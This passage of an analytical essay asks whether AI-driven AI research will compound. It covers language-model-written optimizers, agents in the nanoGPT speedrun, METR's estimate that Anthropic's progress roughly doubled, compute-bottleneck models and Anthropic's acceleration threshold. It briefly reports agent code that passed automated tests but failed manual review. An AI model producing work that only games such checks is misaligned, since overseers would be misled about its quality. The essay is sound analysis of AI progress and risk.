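Language models can also write rules for training other networks, the same kind of rule as Google's VeLO and Lion. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to find such rules for agents that play games or control simulated robots. One was to train a small neural network as the rule, mostly with evolution strategies, the method used to train VeLO. Others converted that network into a second network or a formula. The last was to ask o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to write a rule as code, starting from a human-designed one.

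The outcome depended on the kind of rule:

- For a simple optimizer that used only the weights, the gradients and their running averages, the language model's code was by far the best, on both familiar and new tasks.
- For a part of PPO, a standard training method, the model's code did worse than the evolved network on the tasks used in the search but best on new ones. It stayed close to the original human formula, which already worked on a wide range of tasks.
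- For an optimizer with many more inputs, the model failed badly. Many of its programs produced errors, and it couldn't make good use of the extra information.
- In a version of that optimizer with a memory, the model started from Adam. Its best rule did better on new tasks than the evolved network, but was almost the same as Adam.

A fifth comparison was impossible because no suitable human rule existed for the language model to start from.

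The language model usually needed to test only tens of rules, whereas evolution tests thousands, so it won some of these comparisons with much less computation. It also had an advantage that this count excludes, because the researchers tuned its rules' learning rates separately for each task, while the evolved networks needed no such tuning. Goldie and colleagues did not run a direct search over code like the one that found Lion, because it would have taken too much computation. Their experiment shows that a language model can beat evolved neural networks, but not that it beats program search. Current models are far more capable than o3-mini, so they may no longer fail with many inputs.

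### The nanoGPT speedrun

The best record of how language models compare with human researchers comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by Keller Jordan, one of Muon's inventors. Contestants try to train a language model with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. From May 2024 to March 2026, they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

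METR classified all 77 records by the depth and origin of the idea. Four are credited to an AI agent and a person together. Two of these mainly made low-level code more efficient, one improved the connections that skip layers and the way the GPUs work together, and one changed the training schedule. None contained a deep idea or one that originated in the contest. But only a third of the records since January 2025 contained an invention, so even if agents and people were equally inventive, all four would lack one about 20% of the time.

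New inventions also contributed less to the contest than borrowed or adapted ideas did. By METR's count, ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas multiplied that speed by 3.0, and new inventions, including Muon, multiplied it by another 1.6. A searcher that only applies known ideas well can therefore make large gains on this task. The record leaves out failed attempts and the computing time that the agents used, so we can't tell from it how many attempts or how much computing their successes took.

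The agents have improved quickly. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that they struggled even to reproduce earlier records when given detailed hints. In June 2026, Recursive's system cut the record time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or by 2.8%.

A second version of the contest fixes the architecture and the data and counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimizer, its settings and schedules, and the starting weights. This setup is the closest to the search for Lion. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week attempt with two agents, one running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They ran about 10,000 experiments and used 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

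The agents reached their results by building on work people had just published. A central component of both agents' final optimizers was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had posted during the contest. Opus found it only because the researchers restarted the agent, which made it check the latest entries again. In a separate run, the agents had to propose unpublished ideas, and they failed to improve on the baseline.

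The models also added components but seldom checked whether the old ones still helped, and removing some of the old ones later saved about 20 steps. GPT-5.5 often stopped runs before the learning rate had come down, so it may have rejected optimizers that would have done well by the end. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

In August 2026, the company repeated the experiment without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 language models, each on eight H200s. The agents started from a tuned version of Muon that needed 3,290 steps. By then, people had claimed a record of 2,600 steps. To count as a success, a new recipe had to reach the target on average over eight training runs. The table shows some of the results.

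| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed (%) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8 | 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in the earlier attempt, when it could read other people's entries. It also had far more computing time then, so internet access explains only part of the difference. Fable 5 came close to the human record without outside help, though it may have learned some of the relevant methods in training.

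Most of the models came up with similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new. The better models ran better experiments, repeating borderline tests with different random seeds and retesting old ideas whenever the recipe changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt the result individually but improved it together, and one such late test saved 31 steps.

These are each model's best results, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the order of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is uncertain. Fable 5's lead is much too large to be luck.

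Prime Intellect compared the models with one another and with people, but not with a classical search. This gap matters because many of the successful changes were new schedules and constants, which an ordinary tuning program can also find. The company is also not convinced that methods from such a contest would work in large training runs. Some do. Muon, for example, was used in this contest before it was used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model. But people invented Muon, and the agents' recipes have yet to pass a similar test.

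## Whether the precedent applies to automated AI research

Critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had rediscovered part of AutoML. If they are right, the record of the older searches is a forecast for the new ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier automation of AI design brought modest gains, which did not compound.
2. AI research by language models resembles it in the ways that kept those gains modest.
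3. Language models will therefore bring modest gains too.

The claim about the past is mostly sound. No search found anything comparable to the transformer, and designs found by search account for only a small part of the compute that better methods have saved since 2012. But researchers tested directly for compounding only in learned optimizers. NASNet had no way of making the next search faster, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about a tool that could. Most of the argument therefore depends on how closely automated AI research resembles these earlier methods.

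### What has stayed the same

Experiments still take a long time. A language model can write the code for a new architecture in minutes, but the network then has to be trained, and at Amazon a single trial took up to 19 hours. A better searcher wastes fewer trials, but each trial takes just as long unless the searcher also improves the training itself.

The proxy gap also remains. It misled the agent in the ten-week study, and no one has yet shown that the agents' recipes from the nanoGPT speedrun work in large training runs. Unlike the older searches, language models can read about which methods scale, which gives them one defence against the gap.

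Gains are also still concentrated in work that is easy to score. AlphaEvolve could time its kernel on the real chip, which showed immediately whether it had succeeded. Much other work has no such test. When METR (2025) gave an AI agent real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. That result dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how good current models are. But it shows that the proxy gap exists outside neural network design, because passing the tests was a proxy for being usable.

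### What has changed

Architecture search automated one step of a project, so in the earlier example even an instantaneous search would only have cut the project from 100 days to 60. A language model can help with the other steps too. If only 10 of the 100 days need a person and the model does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days.

The share of the work that language models now do is hard to establish. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objects to such measures because having AI changes what work a company does. A company might run hundreds of minor analyses that it would once have skipped,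 which would raise AI's share even if the important work went no faster.

Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Infobae's report on the company's October securities filing. In a limiting case described in a comment on an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR, half the work is something other than coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Speeding up coding alone can then at most double useful output. Either much of the extra code is worth less than the old code, or the other work has become faster too.

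The more important change is that a better language model is also a better researcher. EfficientNet was no better than NASNet at proposing architectures, because neither could do it. In Prime Intellect's test without internet access, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came much closer to the human record than the older GPT-5.5 did. The newer model had a longer run, so the difference is only a rough guide, but it is evidence that progress in general models carries over to optimizer design. In the growth formula, the exponent s is above zero, which was not true of most architecture searches.

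Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this feedback might be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating through better software, without more or better chips. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), some economic models imply that the feedback could compress many years of progress into months, but there is significant disagreement. Leaders of AI companies have since made bolder claims. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, as saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", the point at which machines begin to speed up their own development.

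AI could substantially accelerate research before it fully automates it. METR (2026) criticized a February risk report from Anthropic for overlooking this possibility.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

The main reply to Eth and Davidson is that research needs experiments as well as researchers. If AI multiplies the amount of thinking but the number of chips stays the same, ideas will pile up waiting for a test. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula like this one:

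R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the pace at which researchers find improvements, L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. All three start at 1. The constant ρ sets how easily labour and compute replace each other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes R = √(L × C), a form of the Cobb–Douglas function used in economics. The table shows the pace when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

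| How well labour replaces compute | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Moderately (ρ near 0) | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| Well (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 30 | none |

In the first row, even unlimited research labour from AI would only double the pace. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closest to reality, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implied that labour and compute are good substitutes, but the same data implied that they are poor substitutes once the model accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

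The history of architecture search offers some support for both sides of the question of whether human labour can replace compute. ENAS needed far less compute than NASNet because it used weight sharing, an idea that came from human researchers. But shared weights gave the search poorer information about each design, and some facts about a design, such as whether its advantage grows with size, can be learned only from large experiments.

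Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, approached the question from the other end. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, and asked how much AI must be helping researchers if a company's overall progress has doubled. The calculation has three steps:

- Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
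- Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In the moderate case in the table, tripling the pace with the same compute takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12-fold, which Cotra considers surprisingly close. The agreement is weak evidence. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing the tools made them faster. METR also judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

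The calculation is more useful in reverse, as a way to judge from an observed speed-up how tightly compute limits progress. If labour substituted poorly for compute, as in the first row of the table, methods could improve at most twice as fast, and overall progress could rise only to 1.5 times its old pace. If AI doubled the pace of overall progress, that would therefore count against a tight compute bottleneck, provided that compute for experiments had grown no faster than before. A speed-up to 1.3 or 1.4 times the old pace would not, because it is within the 1.5 limit.

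### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

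The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates depend on how METR analysed it:

| Analysis of AECI scores since October 2025 | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

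According to METR, the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

The index measures what finished models can do, not how fast anyone works or how much compute a better method saves. It also has no natural unit. A rise from 100 to 110 need not be the same amount of progress as one from 150 to 160, so whether progress is "twice as fast" depends partly on the scale. Tests that are too easy also make progress harder to measure. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest problems in METR's test suite, which made it difficult to say how good the model was and whether the apparent acceleration was real. The problem has grown since then, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model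 capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The tasks in such benchmarks are mostly self-contained and have clear answers. Judging by the precedent, progress on them should be fast, so the figure of two is consistent with the claim that gains come mainly where scoring is easy.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1.0 to 2.0, for example, it would be about 1.2 without AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

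Outsiders cannot check these last conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of bottlenecks, both of which a reader would need to decide whether the precedent applies. METR took no payment, so it had no financial stake in the answer, and its staff saw figures on training, internal models, and forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access, and it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

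Even the public part rests heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the released models alone could fit a single large step, Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He finds that explanation hard to maintain once Anthropic's internal models are included. He regards the acceleration as obvious and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

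Others were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Cotra thanks for help with the calculations, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Someone who used the old searches as a guide might have predicted about the same. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although its lower figures are not.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports the opposite at a different company. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, and said AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives some of the figures. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily,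 and Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment in the organization.

A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) uses the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. This is a much weaker condition than requiring AI to improve itself without human help.

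The two statements can both be true, because one is about whether progress is faster than before and the other is about where it comes from. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be a major factor in progress by supplying the extra effort needed to keep up the old pace. Google may also have changed its view as it gained experience with newer models. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the statement does not show whether the pace changed between October and November. More frequent releases would not show this either, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

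Google's and Anthropic's results do not necessarily conflict. Each company uses its own index, and Anthropic may be further along in handing research to its models. Both reported that AI writes most of their code, but Google's trend was steady and only Anthropic had evidence of a faster pace. That is a reason not to treat AI-written code as a measure of progress.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

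Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account of the July 2026 version, two conditions must hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI taking over R&D, and not to faster growth in compute or other resources.

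The word "expects" makes the threshold an early warning. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on July 1. A comparison over that calendar year would show an increase of only 50%, and a 12-month average would not reach double the old pace until the following July. By then, the company would have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace, perhaps without the safeguards it needed. If each advance speeds up the next, the delay is more harmful. The drawback is that the threshold depends on the company's own forecasts rather than on an observation that outsiders could check, at least in principle.

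The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year on average before AI helped much, but by 13 a year in its best sustained period, and now rises by 20. The current pace is twice the average but only about 1.5 times that of the best period. METR compared the recent pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, so its estimate that the pace about doubled does not automatically satisfy the policy.

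Anthropic's description of its position changed over the autumn. In August it publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

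METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. Cotra had gone further four days earlier, writing that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. They therefore disagree about what has happened so far. Anthropic now expects AI to at least double its pace, which is hard to reconcile with the modest gains expected from the precedent.

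Anthropic had mixed incentives in making this announcement. Rapid progress appeals to investors but also invites regulation, and the company was selling shares while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. The statement is evidence of what Anthropic believes, which is informative because the company has seen the redacted data, but it does not replace a measurement.

### Telling a one-off gain from a compounding one

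A single year of fast progress fits several explanations. In this example, an index rose by 10 points a year before AI began to help:

| Kind of gain | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A lasting doubling of the pace | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A rising pace | 20 | 28 | 39 |

All three look the same after the first year, and METR's data on the faster period cover only about a year. A large step is a realistic possibility. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented reasoning models, and a single invention can raise scores for a while without making the next one easier to find.

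If ideas are getting harder to find, and the company's staff and computing power grow no faster than before, AI has to help more each year to maintain the doubled pace. The steady 20 points a year in the middle row could therefore reflect gains that compound just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Recognizing this would require knowing how much research effort and compute went into each year's progress, as well as the benchmark scores.

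A company could measure the feedback more directly by randomly assigning research projects to teams with either last year's model or this year's, giving both groups the same computing power, and comparing how much training compute their discoveries save. METR's 2025 trial compared developers with and without AI tools, but it measured the time they took on software tasks. The compute savings would have to be confirmed in a full-size training run to avoid another proxy gap. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether better models find improvements faster. Metz and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether VeLO could train its successor better than Adam could.

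A company could also test the compute bottleneck by giving some of its AI-assisted teams half the usual computing power. In the formula above, with ten times the original labour, halving compute would cut the pace of discovery by 48% if labour replaces compute poorly, 29% in the moderate case, and 14% if it replaces compute well. These differences are large enough to detect with a reasonable number of projects, although a team might need months to adapt to having less compute.

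The least disruptive method is for a company to record, for every change that makes it into a new model's training recipe, who or what proposed it, how much compute it saved at full scale, and how much labour and compute went into finding it, including failed attempts. If a 1% saving takes less labour and compute to find with each generation of models, the gains are compounding faster than ideas are getting harder to find. If it keeps taking more even as the models improve, AI is helping, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty.
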